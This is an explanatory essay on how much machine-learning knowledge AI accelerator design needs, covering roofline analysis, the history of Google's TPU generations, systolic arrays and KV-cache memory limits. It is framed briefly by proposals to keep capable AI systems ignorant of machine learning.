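# Does designing AI accelerators require knowledge of machine learning?

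## What does a chip designer decide, and what could be kept from one?

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that runs the arithmetic of neural networks faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. Examples include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill most AI data centres. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue.

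It is unclear how much the designer of an AI accelerator must know about machine learning, meaning how people build, train and judge neural networks, beyond the arithmetic the networks perform. This matters because some proposals for safer AI would let a system do science and engineering but keep it ignorant of machine learning, so that it would be of little use for building stronger AI. If such a system can design a good accelerator from a list of multiplications and deadlines, it can speed up AI a great deal without learning what a neural network is. If it can't, its ignorance would limit it to general-purpose improvements, such as denser memory, that help AI along with everything else.

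### What a neural network computes

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, define an artificial neuron as a nonlinear function, for instance max(0, value), of a weighted sum of its inputs. The multipliers in that sum are the network's weights. The numbers that pass from one layer of neurons to the next are its activations. All the neurons in a layer read the same inputs, and a server usually has several inputs waiting, so the sums for a layer amount to one matrix multiplication. With two inputs, two neurons and small numbers:

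```
inputs       weights        sums
[ 1  2 ]  ×  [  3  0 ]  =  [  1  8 ]
[ 0  1 ]     [ -1  4 ]     [ -1  4 ]
```

Each row on the left is one input, and each column of weights is one neuron. The top-left sum is 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. The function max(0, value) then turns the −1 into 0 and leaves the other sums unchanged. The result goes on to the next layer. Computing the product takes eight multiplications and four additions, and it uses each weight twice, once per input. Real layers differ mainly in size. In LLaMA 2-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion weights, each input row holds 5,120 numbers.

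Training is the search for good weights. The computer runs examples forward through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and works backward through the layers to find which way to nudge each weight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward pass and four more in the backward pass. Using the finished network, called inference, takes only the forward pass. Large matrix products dominate the computation in both, but training needs far more memory. For a model of 13 billion weights, *All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of the textbook, puts the activations that training has to store at around 2.5 terabytes, while inference needs 26 gigabytes for the weights and some space for a cache.

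That cache comes from attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a short row of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into positive proportions that add up to 1 (a function called softmax), and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols:

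Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key. So attention is two matrix products with a softmax between them.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as a text grows, so a server stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for each new token. The cache for one text takes up 2 × (bytes per number) × (length of a key) × (key-value heads) × (layers) × (tokens) bytes, where a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. In LLaMA 2-13B, with 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, this comes to 2 × 2 × 128 × 40 × 40 × 8,192 bytes, or 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such texts take up more memory than the model's weights.

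The 16 bits are also a choice. Scientific computing usually works with 32 or 64 bits per number, whereas neural networks mostly run in low precision, meaning 16 bits or fewer. Quantisation goes further by rounding the numbers to narrow integers, often 8 bits wide, which Jouppi and colleagues say are usually good enough for inference. According to the figures they cite, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and for addition the advantage is 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

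### Memory traffic and the roofline model

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it. Whether the multipliers or the memory set the pace depends on a program's operational intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it performs per byte fetched from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple rule, the roofline model:

speed = min(peak rate, bandwidth × operational intensity)

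A hypothetical chip might do 100 trillion operations per second and fetch 1 trillion bytes per second. On this chip, a program with an intensity of 20 runs at no more than 20 trillion operations per second, a fifth of the multipliers' capacity. Doubling the bandwidth would double the program's speed, but doubling the number of multipliers would not help. A program with an intensity of 400 already runs at the full 100 trillion, so money spent on faster memory would be wasted.

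The intensity of a matrix product can be calculated from the sizes of the arrays. Multiplying B input rows of length D by a D × F block of weights takes about 2BDF operations, and at two bytes per number the chip moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights account for most of the bytes moved, and the intensity is roughly B, the number of input rows that share each weight. That number was two in the toy example. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* applies this to Google's TPU v5e, which performs 197 trillion operations and loads 0.82 trillion bytes per second. The ratio is 240, so the chip needs at least 240 tokens at a time to keep its multipliers busy.

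Reading a long prompt easily meets that threshold because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, but writing the answer doesn't, because each new token depends on the last. A server that answers many users at once can share the weights among them, but each user has a separate KV cache. With S tokens in the cache and T new ones, attention in the standard design has an intensity of ST/(S + T), which is about 1 when T is 1. Since the threshold is 240, the multipliers are idle for over 99% of the time the chip spends on attention. Fetching data from off-chip memory also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit fetch at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an on-chip arithmetic operation.

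These calculations don't depend on what the numbers represent. Someone who believed the arrays described airflow over a wing would also get 240. Jouppi and colleagues took the roofline model from high-performance computing, not machine learning, and adapted it to the TPU.

### The stages of a design

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents as chip architects, describes the architect's work as a loop of analysing the workload, choosing or inventing a mechanism, modelling how well it will perform, and refining. The workload is the set of programs the chip will run, including their sizes, how often they run and their response-time limits. The loop is part of a longer sequence of engineering stages, which differ a lot in the information they use.

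Workload analysis comes first. Engineers study programs, or recordings of them running, to find how often each operation occurs, how large its arrays are, and how long a user will wait for the answer. Some of this is measurement, but deciding which programs are worth measuring takes knowledge of the business or the field.

In the architecture stage, designers choose the number and shape of the multiplier grids, the amount of on-chip memory, the bandwidth to off-chip memory, the links to other chips and the number formats. They base these choices on the workload analysis and on budgets for area, power and cost. The number formats differ from the other choices because designers can use array sizes to estimate what 8-bit multipliers would save, but not to determine whether 8 bits are enough.

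Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's circuits as stored values and the logic that updates them on each clock cycle. They work from the architecture specification. For a grid of 8-bit multipliers, the specification has to give the bit widths, the timing and the behaviour when a sum overflows, but it can leave out what the grid is for.

Verification checks the RTL against the specification, typically by running both on huge numbers of test cases and comparing the outputs, but sometimes by mathematical proof. It can establish that an 8-bit multiplier multiplies correctly, but not whether 8 bits was a sensible choice.

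Physical layout turns the RTL code into a design a factory can make. Software converts the code into logic gates, and then engineers and their tools place the gates and route the wires. The textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* lists the factory's design rules as the governing constraint at this stage. Engineers also work to timing and power targets. They lay out a multiplier the same way whether it is for a language model or a radar set.

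Finally, the chip needs software. A compiler translates whole models into the chip's instructions, and kernels are short, heavily tuned programs for single operations such as attention. The people who write these need the chip's instruction set and memory sizes. They also need the models again, or at least a list of the models' operations in order.

In principle, an understanding of machine learning can inform the first and last stages, while the three in between need only a specification. In practice, the stages feed back into one another. If the layout team reports that the chip is 10% too large, the architects can cut memory, cut multipliers, or narrow a number format. To consider narrowing the format, they have to know how much loss of accuracy the application can tolerate.

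### Three things a designer might know

It helps to split "knowledge of machine learning" into parts, because a designer can have one without the others.

The most basic is the workload description, a list of operations, array sizes, data movements and time limits that can omit what the programs are for. It is enough for every calculation in the roofline examples above. Strictly speaking, it isn't machine learning knowledge, though only someone with access to the models could have compiled it.

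A designer also needs to know how much error the application tolerates. A payroll program and an image classifier might both multiply large arrays, but you can't tell from the arithmetic alone that the first must be exact to the penny while the second gives the same label after heavy rounding. The designer could learn the tolerance by understanding why neural networks tolerate rounding, or could simply be given a number. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent must design a network together with an accelerator that computes inside its memory, and an automatic checker enforces a minimum accuracy and a maximum chip area. An agent could reach that accuracy by trial and error without knowing why the network stays accurate, although somebody who understood the subject chose the minimum and built the test.

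The designer also needs a view of where models are heading, because *AI Acceleration* puts the design and manufacture of a custom chip at two to five years, by which time the models may have changed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists current trends and the part of the hardware each one strains. Mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative blocks of weights (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and use only a few for each token, need more memory capacity, more bandwidth and faster links between chips. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text, which also fill memory. Diffusion models, which produce all their tokens together and then refine them over repeated passes, raise only the demand for arithmetic. So a designer who expects diffusion to win should add multipliers, while one who expects mixture-of-experts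 models to stay should spend the same area and money on memory and links, and a description of today's workload is not enough to decide between them.

People inside the field can't reliably make this forecast either. Ma and Patterson recount how Cerebras and Groq, two makers of AI chips, filled their chips with fast on-chip memory to avoid using the off-chip kind. The plan was plausible when the companies started a decade ago, but language models outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory. Whatever they knew about the neural networks of the day did not prevent this, which suggests that knowing machine learning helps a designer less with forecasts than with the other choices. Two companies are limited evidence, though, and a designer with no forecast at all might have done worse.

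An expert can also write tolerances and forecasts into a specification as bare numbers, such as "8-bit weights are acceptable" or "allow for a million tokens of context". A designer can act on these without understanding them. The original question could therefore be about designing a chip when nobody involved knows machine learning, or only when the designer doesn't, and the second is much easier.

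### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Knowing what an application tolerates matters only for design changes that alter the chip's answers beyond ordinary rounding (adding the same numbers in a different order can shift the last digit). A designer can check a result-preserving change, which stays within that rounding, against the old outputs. A result-changing change is acceptable only if the application tolerates the difference, so someone has to judge or test what is good enough.

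FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, computes attention without changing the result. The obvious method writes out a table of scores for every pair of tokens, which is enormous for a long text. FlashAttention instead takes the keys and values in chunks small enough for on-chip memory and keeps three running quantities: the highest score so far, the sum of the exponentials of the scores measured from that maximum, and the weighted total of the values. If a new chunk contains a higher score, the kernel multiplies the old totals by exp(old maximum − new maximum). How To Scale Your Model explains that this works because subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, but memory traffic drops drastically. A mathematician could find this trick using only the attention formula and a roofline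 chart, though that doesn't mean it was easy to find.

Grouped-query attention, by contrast, changes what the model computes, because several heads share one set of keys and values. In a worked example with LLaMA 2-13B, How To Scale Your Model cuts the 40 key-value heads to 8, which makes the KV cache five times smaller. With eight users at once on eight TPU v5e chips, the theoretical output rises from 659 to 1,429 tokens per second. The change is worth making only because, as the same chapter notes, model quality has turned out to be relatively insensitive to it. Nobody could derive that experimental finding about neural networks from the array sizes. Grouped-query attention is also an example of hardware-software co-design, in which engineers choose the chip and the model together and adjust each to the other.

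A model's tolerance for error can affect even how chips communicate. Ma and Patterson suggest that if language models don't need perfect communication, a system could stop waiting for late messages between chips and use fake data or an earlier result instead. An engineer who knew only the workload description would treat the substitution as a bug.

In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) compares methods for managing the cache and finds two that don't change the model's output. Paging stores the cache in small blocks to avoid reserving space that goes unused, and prefix sharing keeps one copy of an opening that several requests have in common. Both save capacity but do little for bandwidth, which is the tighter limit when a model is generating text. Savings in bandwidth mostly came with a measurable loss of quality, so a designer who makes only result-preserving changes would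 have to forgo most of them. But Singh's comparison covers ways of managing the cache on a given chip, and someone designing a new chip can also add bandwidth, which preserves every result.

A design idea that preserves a model's results isn't necessarily easier to find than one that changes them. Wang and colleagues name quantisation, sparsity (skipping or removing part of the weights) and disaggregated serving (reading prompts on one set of machines and writing answers on another) as reframings that a search over a narrow, predefined space of designs would not naturally produce. Disaggregated serving, unlike quantisation, doesn't change the answers, but someone still had to look beyond the single chip and notice that inference is two different jobs. A designer who lacks machine learning knowledge might therefore miss an idea for that reason or because the search was too narrow, and the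 outcome would look the same. To tell the two causes apart, one has to examine each design choice, in chips that companies have built and in designs that automated searches and AI agents have produced, and ask which of the three kinds of knowledge it required.

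## What did the designers of Google's TPUs use their knowledge of workloads for?

Google's first TPU went into service in 2015. Two years later, Jouppi and colleagues published their reasons for its main features and admitted several misjudgements, so it is possible to examine what the team had to know for each design choice.

### The voice search projection

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for the company's data centres since 2006, but had concluded that the few programs able to use it could run almost for free on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013 after a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. The company bought ordinary GPUs for training and started an urgent project to build its own inference chip, aiming for ten times the GPUs' cost-performance.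 The team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

To make that projection, somebody had to measure how much computing a second of speech takes, guess how much people would talk to their phones, and expect neural networks to take over speech recognition. Only the last of these involved machine learning, and it may not have taken much understanding. Neural networks had cut word error rates by 30%, the biggest gain in 20 years, and a manager could act on that figure without knowing how a network works. The projection gave Google a reason to build a chip but little guidance on how to build it.

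### The matrix unit and its accumulators

The core of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. Each one does an 8-bit multiply-and-add per clock cycle, so at 700 million cycles per second the grid can do up to 92 trillion operations per second. The designers relied on the networks' tolerance for rounding when they chose 8 bits, but not when they chose the grid's layout and size.

The layout is a systolic array, an idea that Kung and Leiserson published in 1980. Each cell of the grid holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move across the grid. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum that also moves through the grid. One read from on-chip memory therefore feeds 256 multiplications, which saves energy. To design this layout, an engineer needs to know that the chip will multiply large matrices, but not what the matrices are for.

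Each row of inputs that passes through the grid produces 256 sums. These are usually partial, because a layer's weights rarely fit into the grid at once, so the chip keeps them in rows of accumulators until later blocks of weights complete them. The team settled on 4,096 rows of accumulators, and the calculation is worth following:

- The grid performs 65,536 × 700 million, or about 46 trillion, multiply-and-adds per second.
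- The memory delivers 34 billion bytes of weights per second.
- Dividing gives about 1,350 multiply-and-adds per byte. This is the ridge point of the roofline, the intensity at which memory and multipliers keep pace with each other. (Jouppi and colleagues count a multiply-and-add as one operation here.)
- A new block of weights takes about 1,350 cycles to arrive, and the grid takes in one input row per cycle. So each block must serve about 1,350 input rows, or the grid will stand idle while it waits for the next.
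- The team rounded 1,350 up to 2,048 and then doubled it, so that the compiler could use one half of the accumulators while the grid filled the other.

All of these numbers describe the chip. The calculation also assumes a workload in which a server would have over a thousand inputs ready to share each block of weights, and this assumption turned out to be wrong.

Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model to check whether a bigger grid would have been better, and found that it would not. One of their applications, which multiplies by a 600 × 600 matrix of weights, shows why. A 256-wide grid covers the matrix in nine steps of 2 microseconds, or 18 in total. A 512-wide grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds. The bigger grid is slower because more of it is filled with padding. The nine smaller blocks cover 768 × 768 positions,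 of which 61% hold real weights, whereas the four larger blocks cover 1,024 × 1,024, of which only 34% do.

A designer could work this out from a list of array sizes, but the list has to be current. LLaMA 2-13B has rows of 5,120 numbers, which divide evenly by 512, so the bigger grid would waste nothing on padding for that model. Ironwood, Google's TPU of 2025, offers 512 × 512 grids for 8-bit numbers.

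### The buffer and the missing parts

A 24 MiB buffer takes up almost a third of the first TPU. It holds activations between layers so that the chip doesn't have to send them to off-chip memory. The team sized it to let multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, process up to 2,048 inputs at a time. That choice again depended on the sizes of the arrays and the assumption of large batches. The designers also chose 24 MiB because it matched the physical width of the matrix unit and simplified the compiler, which they had to write quickly.

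They used it to simplify the chip, leaving out most of what makes a general-purpose processor complicated. The chip has no caches, which keep copies of data that a program may soon need again, and no branch prediction, which guesses the path a program will take. It also runs a single thread, in order. The omitted features speed up the average case but make timing less predictable, and Google's services had to limit their slowest responses. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The neural networks in these services perform the same steps for every input, so there is little to guess, and the compiler can plan data movements in advance. Control logic takes up 2% of the chip. The team needed to know only that the order of operations was fixed and the deadline was strict to justify this design, and a description of the workload includes both facts.

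Jouppi and colleagues noticed that the TPU could avoid wasted work by skipping multiplications by the zeros that max(0, value) produces, but they didn't have time to build this in. The designers of Cnvlutin, a research accelerator, found that 44% of activations were zeros and made it 1.4 times as fast by skipping them. Skipping a multiplication by zero doesn't change the result. An engineer could have spotted the zeros in recordings of the actual numbers without knowing any theory, but someone who knows about max(0, value) has a reason to look for them.

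### How well the chip worked

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six applications that represented 95% of the inference load in Google's data centres. Two were MLPs and two were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence step by step and carry a state forward. The other two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same weights to many small neighbourhoods of an image. On average, the TPU ran 15 to 30 times faster than an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

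The speedups varied widely around these averages. One MLP ran 60 times faster on the TPU than on the GPU, while one RNN ran at the same speed on both. The comparison with the CPU also somewhat favors the TPU, because the CPU ran the networks in floating point. When the team wrote an 8-bit version of one network for the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If every network had gained that much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt (excluding the host server's power) would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, which is still large.

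The TPU is a good chip, but it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications, all except the CNNs. MLPs accounted for 61% of use, more than any other type. The larger of the two test MLPs processed 200 inputs at a time, but the grid needs 1,350 to stay busy, so the roofline caps this application at 15% of peak speed. It reached 13%. The TPU still beat its rivals because 8-bit multipliers take so little chip area and power that the team could leave most of them idle.

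### What the experts got wrong

Many services adopted the TPU, but their developers often preferred fast responses to full batches. The developers of one RNN gave their response-time limit as 10 milliseconds in 2014 and had cut it to 7 by the time they moved the program to the chip. Some people at Google had suggested in 2014 that applications would use batches big enough to keep the TPU at its peak, or that response times wouldn't matter as much. One of the applications driving the project was offline image processing, which can wait, and the intuition was that interactive services would collect bigger batches too.

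Shortening response times by even a few milliseconds reduced the number of requests the TPU could handle. With 250 inputs at a time, the larger MLP ran at 280,000 requests per second, but the slowest 1% took 10 milliseconds or more. To bring that down to 7 milliseconds, the developers had to reduce the batch to 200, which lowered the rate to 225,000 requests per second, about 80% of what it had been. Under the same limit, the CPU and GPU fell much further, to 42% and 37% of their best rates.

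The chip's slow memory limited performance much more when batches were smaller. If applications had run in batches of 2,048, 34 gigabytes per second would have been enough. In the performance model, quadrupling the bandwidth tripled average performance, whereas quadrupling the clock rate did almost nothing on average. The team also modelled a version of the TPU with the K80's faster memory. Its ridge point fell from 1,350 to 250, and its performance, weighted by how much Google used each application, was 3.2 times as high, even after allowing for the time the host computer spends communicating with the chip. The extra memory channels would have enlarged the chip by about 10%, roughly the area the team could have recovered by shrinking the buffer to the 14 MiB that the applications eventually needed. I don't think this was all misjudgement, because designing the faster memory interface would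 have taken longer than the schedule allowed.

The oversized buffer was also useful for a while. The applications used all 24 MiB until programmers finished a better memory allocator, 18 months after the first deployment.

A deeper understanding of neural networks wouldn't have corrected the error about batches, because response-time limits come from users, who stop using slow services, and from the product teams who notice them leaving. But a designer working only from a workload description would have made the same error, because in 2014 the description would have contained the same wrong numbers.

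Academic architects made a different mistake by concentrating on CNNs, which were winning image recognition contests at the time but made up about 5% of the load in Google's data centres. All nine papers on neural network accelerators at the 2016 International Symposium on Computer Architecture, a leading conference in the field, dealt with CNNs, and only two mentioned any other type of network. CNNs may be more common in phones and cameras, and some of the nine designs could have suited those devices. For data centres, though, familiarity with machine learning research led architects to the wrong workload, and a count of what the servers were running would have been a better guide.

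### How the workload changed

Even a perfect count goes out of date. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, published the shares of Google's TPUs that each type of network used:

| Network type | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
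| RNNs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| CNNs | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the 2020 figures are for inference and the 2022 figures are for training. A company may keep serving old models long after it stops training new ones, which could explain some of the apparent drop in RNNs between 2020 and 2022. The 2016 and 2020 columns are more comparable because both cover inference. Between those years, RNNs stayed at 29%, MLPs and recommendation models lost more than half their share, and transformers rose from zero to 28%.

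*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers made up 74% of the internal workload on Google's training TPUs in 2026. RNNs made up less than 0.5%, and diffusion models had overtaken CNNs. Google takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy an accelerator, so its designers have repeatedly had to start work on a chip before the models that would dominate its workload existed.

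Individual models also change quickly. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, and its weights grew 4.2-fold. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a TPU for inference, gave 1.5 times a year as the general growth rate of deep networks. A designer could use that rate without knowing any machine learning, but it is only an average. Over five years it implies 7.6-fold growth, nearly twice the growth of the recommendation model.

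### What changed in the chips

If forecasting models were essential to the basic design, the arrival of transformers should have forced Google to start again. It didn't. The second TPU, the first that could train networks, was well under way in May 2016, before anyone had published the transformer. According to Jouppi and colleagues, its block diagram still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood. The quantities, on the other hand, changed enormously:

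| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Off-chip memory (GiB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak operations per byte | Chips in largest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 700 | 66 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 900 | 137 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1,200 | 229 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 166 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7,300 | 316 | 9,216 |

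The operations-per-byte column is peak speed divided by bandwidth.

The old design could run transformers because they combine operations the chip already supported in a new way. In attention, the matrix unit handles the matrix products. A separate vector unit, which applies programmable operations to long rows of numbers, handles the softmax, just as it had handled the nonlinear functions of older networks. The designers of TPU v2 knew a lot about machine learning but nothing about transformers.

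This evidence has limits. The account comes from Google's own architects, and a block diagram is so coarse that it could stay the same despite large changes to the underlying design. Other well-informed designers also did worse. Graphcore, a British chip company, gave its MK2 processor 900 MB of on-chip memory and attached no external memory of the kind the TPU uses. On two standard training benchmarks, TPU v4 systems were over four times faster than Graphcore systems with the same number of chips. The two chips differed in many other ways, so the memory decision may explain only part of the gap.

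Jouppi and colleagues also list six early decisions that they think turned out well and that other makers of training chips adopted: systolic arrays, narrow number formats that favour range over precision, high-bandwidth memory, custom links between chips, on-chip memory under software control, and vector units. Given a description of the operations and the volume of data, a designer could arrive at all of these except the number formats. To choose those, Google had to find out that range matters more than precision in neural networks.

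A forecast of future workloads would have helped Google design the links between chips. TPU v3 connected each chip to four neighbours in a two-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. This suited the training Google did at the time, but large language models have to be split across many chips in several ways at once, and the fixed two-dimensional layout made this harder. TPU v4 uses a three-dimensional torus with six neighbours per chip, which turned out to fit language models well. Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, on TPU v4 for 50 days at 57.8% of peak speed.

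Google's designers hadn't planned it for that purpose. They began work on TPU v4 two years before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which started much of the enthusiasm for large language models. They wanted a machine four times the size of the last one, which created a reliability problem because its 4,096 chips would depend on about a thousand host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all the hosts work at once only 36% of the time. Google therefore connected blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light between fibres. Software can then route around a broken block.

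The mirrors also let users choose the shape of the torus for each job. In one case, Jouppi and colleagues more than doubled the training speed of a language model on 512 chips by rearranging the chips from 4 × 8 × 16 to 8 × 8 × 8 and dividing the model among them differently. An automated search found the better configuration. The switches and their optical parts account for under 5% of the system's cost. They let Google postpone part of the design until it knows which model will run, so its designers have less to forecast.

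Designers can also limit the damage from a bad forecast by keeping specialised circuits small. Recommendation models look up rows in huge tables, such as a table with one row of 100 numbers for each of 80,000 words. Each training example uses only a few rows, so the chip makes many small, scattered reads and does little arithmetic, which is a poor fit for a large matrix unit. Google added a processor called the SparseCore for this work. It occupies about 5% of the chip. TPU v4 runs these models five to seven times slower if the tables are kept in the host computer's memory and the SparseCore is not used.

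An engineer could design the SparseCore from recordings of those reads, but had to judge whether recommendation models would last. Those models' share of the load has fallen since 2016, and the SparseCores now also handle communication between chips and some of the small, irregular operations that occur when a transformer generates text. Google made the SparseCores more general with each generation. RNNs were 29% of the load in 2016, which might have justified special circuits, but Jouppi and colleagues note that such circuits would have been of little use once RNNs lost their popularity.

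Google does now specialise for a broader distinction, between training and inference. Patel and Singh describe how the fifth generation was split into a cheaper chip, the v5e, and a faster one, the v5p, and mention reports that the eighth will have separate chips for training and inference. In their view, every generation puts memory and inference first. The figures in the table only partly support this. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, memory bandwidth grew about tenfold while peak 16-bit speed grew fiftyfold. A program therefore needs almost five times the operational intensity to keep the multipliers busy on Ironwood as on v2, although this requirement did fall once, with the v5p.

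### Betting on today's models

With transformers at 74% of Google's training-chip workload, a designer might go further and build a chip that runs only transformers, or even a single model with its weights fixed in the circuits. A company with many data centres could use transformer-only chips for about three-quarters of the work and ordinary chips for the rest.

A transformer-only chip would gain more over a general-purpose processor than over an accelerator like the first TPU, which has much less left to remove. Control logic takes up only 2% of the first TPU, and dropping the SparseCores from TPU v4 would free 5% of that chip. Fixing a single model's weights in the circuits could save more, because the chip would no longer have to fetch them. On average across the six applications, the first TPU spent 43% of its cycles waiting for weights to arrive. A chip built for a language model would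 still have to fetch the KV cache, though.

The argument against specializing a chip is mostly that models change during its life. Google's architects assume a six-year service life when they calculate a TPU's carbon emissions, so with two to three years of development, a chip has to suit the models of the next eight or nine years. In 2016, MLPs and RNNs together made up 90% of the inference load. By 2022, the corresponding types made up 26% of training. Transformers changed too. In February 2020, all of Google's transformer inference was BERT, a model that reads a text in one pass. By October 2022, large language models, which mostly write one token at a time, used more training capacity than BERT did. The problem is worse for a chip designed for one model. At the recommendation model's pace of a new version every six weeks, 17 versions would appear during a two-year design project. Such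 a chip makes more sense for a model that people will keep using unchanged for years.

Another objection concerns the whole field. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) raise a similar worry in *All in on MatMul*, arguing that matrix multiplication dominates both AI hardware and AI research, and that betting everything on it risks an "innovation monoculture". These arguments support spreading investment over several kinds of hardware, but a company that wants to run today's models cheaply could accept them and still build a matrix chip.

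But Hooker's argument complicates the story of the TPU's long life. RNNs process a sequence one step after another, while transformers process the whole input at once during training, which lets them use large grids of multipliers and learn from much more data. If researchers took up transformers partly because they ran well on existing chips, then TPU v2 suited later models partly because chips like it had influenced which models researchers chose. That would make forecasting easier for the designer of a widely used chip, because researchers would adapt their models to it whether or not the designer understood those models. A newcomer with an unusual chip couldn't count on researchers to do the same.

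Even the single-model chip could be built by a designer with no knowledge of machine learning, since building a given list of numbers into circuits doesn't require knowing what the numbers do. Someone else would have to judge whether the model will still be worth running when the chip is ready.

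## Can matrix units and memory systems be designed from a description of the arithmetic alone?

The TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a design invented by people who were working on problems other than machine learning. That history is better evidence of how far someone could get without knowing machine learning than the work of the TPU's designers, who knew a lot about it.

### A grid of multipliers from 1978

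Kung and Leiserson (1979), in *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)*, proposed cheap special-purpose devices that would attach to a general-purpose computer, such as a PDP-11, and take over its matrix calculations. The devices were meant to multiply matrices, solve systems of linear equations, filter signals and compute Fourier transforms.

Nearly every cell in Kung and Leiserson's arrays repeats one step, c ← c + a × b. It receives the three numbers from its neighbours, computes the new c, and passes all three on at the next clock tick. Only the cells at the edge exchange data with memory. Kung and Leiserson chose this layout mainly because of cost, since identical cells with short, regular wires are cheap to design and fit closely together on a chip.

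AI chips mostly use a version in which the weights stay in place, which Yüzügüler, Sönmez and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-out Systolic Arrays*, describe in detail. The toy matrix product from earlier, with inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1), needs a grid of four cells, one for each weight. Inputs move to the right and partial sums move down:

| Cycle | Top left (weight 3) | Top right (weight 0) | Bottom left (weight −1) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
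|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×3 = 3 | | | |
| 2 | 0×3 = 0 | 1×0 = 0 | 3 + 2×(−1) = **1** | |
| 3 | | 0×0 = 0 | 0 + 1×(−1) = **−1** | 0 + 2×4 = **8** |
| 4 | | | | 0 + 1×4 = **4** |

The first number of each input enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the partial sum arrives from above. The finished sums, in bold, leave at the bottom. The grid reads each input number from memory once and uses it twice. Half of the cells in the table are idle, but that share shrinks as more inputs pass through the grid in succession.

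Kung's *Why Systolic Architectures?* (1982) explained the value of this reuse with a calculation that anticipates the roofline model. If a memory delivers 10 million bytes per second and every operation needs two new bytes, the device can't do more than 5 million operations per second, however fast its circuits are. Using each byte six times would raise the limit to 30 million.

Kung then listed problems that suit systolic arrays, including image filtering, sorting, string matching and database operations. Neural networks aren't on the list, and the "weights" in Kung's main example are the coefficients of a filter. Kung knew of only one naturally occurring problem that had enough reuse but no known systolic design.

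So the inventors of the structure didn't need machine learning, but an engineer who wants to use it still has to know something about the application. Kung gives seven arrays for a single problem, convolution. In each, either the weights or the results stay in place, and the designs also differ in how the other numbers move. If there are more weights than cells, for example, keeping the results in place usually reduces memory traffic. An engineer can make that choice from a list of array sizes. Kung also sets aside the earlier question of whether a task deserves special hardware at all, because the answer depends so much on the application.

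### One instruction for many multiplications

When a processor does a simple addition, nearly all the energy goes on overhead such as reading the instruction, decoding it and fetching the numbers it refers to. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally (2023), reports that one ARM processor uses 250 picojoules for an instruction, while adding two 16-bit integers takes only 0.032 picojoules.

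Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 picojoules. The more arithmetic each instruction starts, the less this matters:

| Instruction | Multiply-and-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Arithmetic plus overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-and-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-and-add | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Dot product of four pairs | 4 | 6 | 36 | 9 |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 64 | 110 | 140 | 2.2 |

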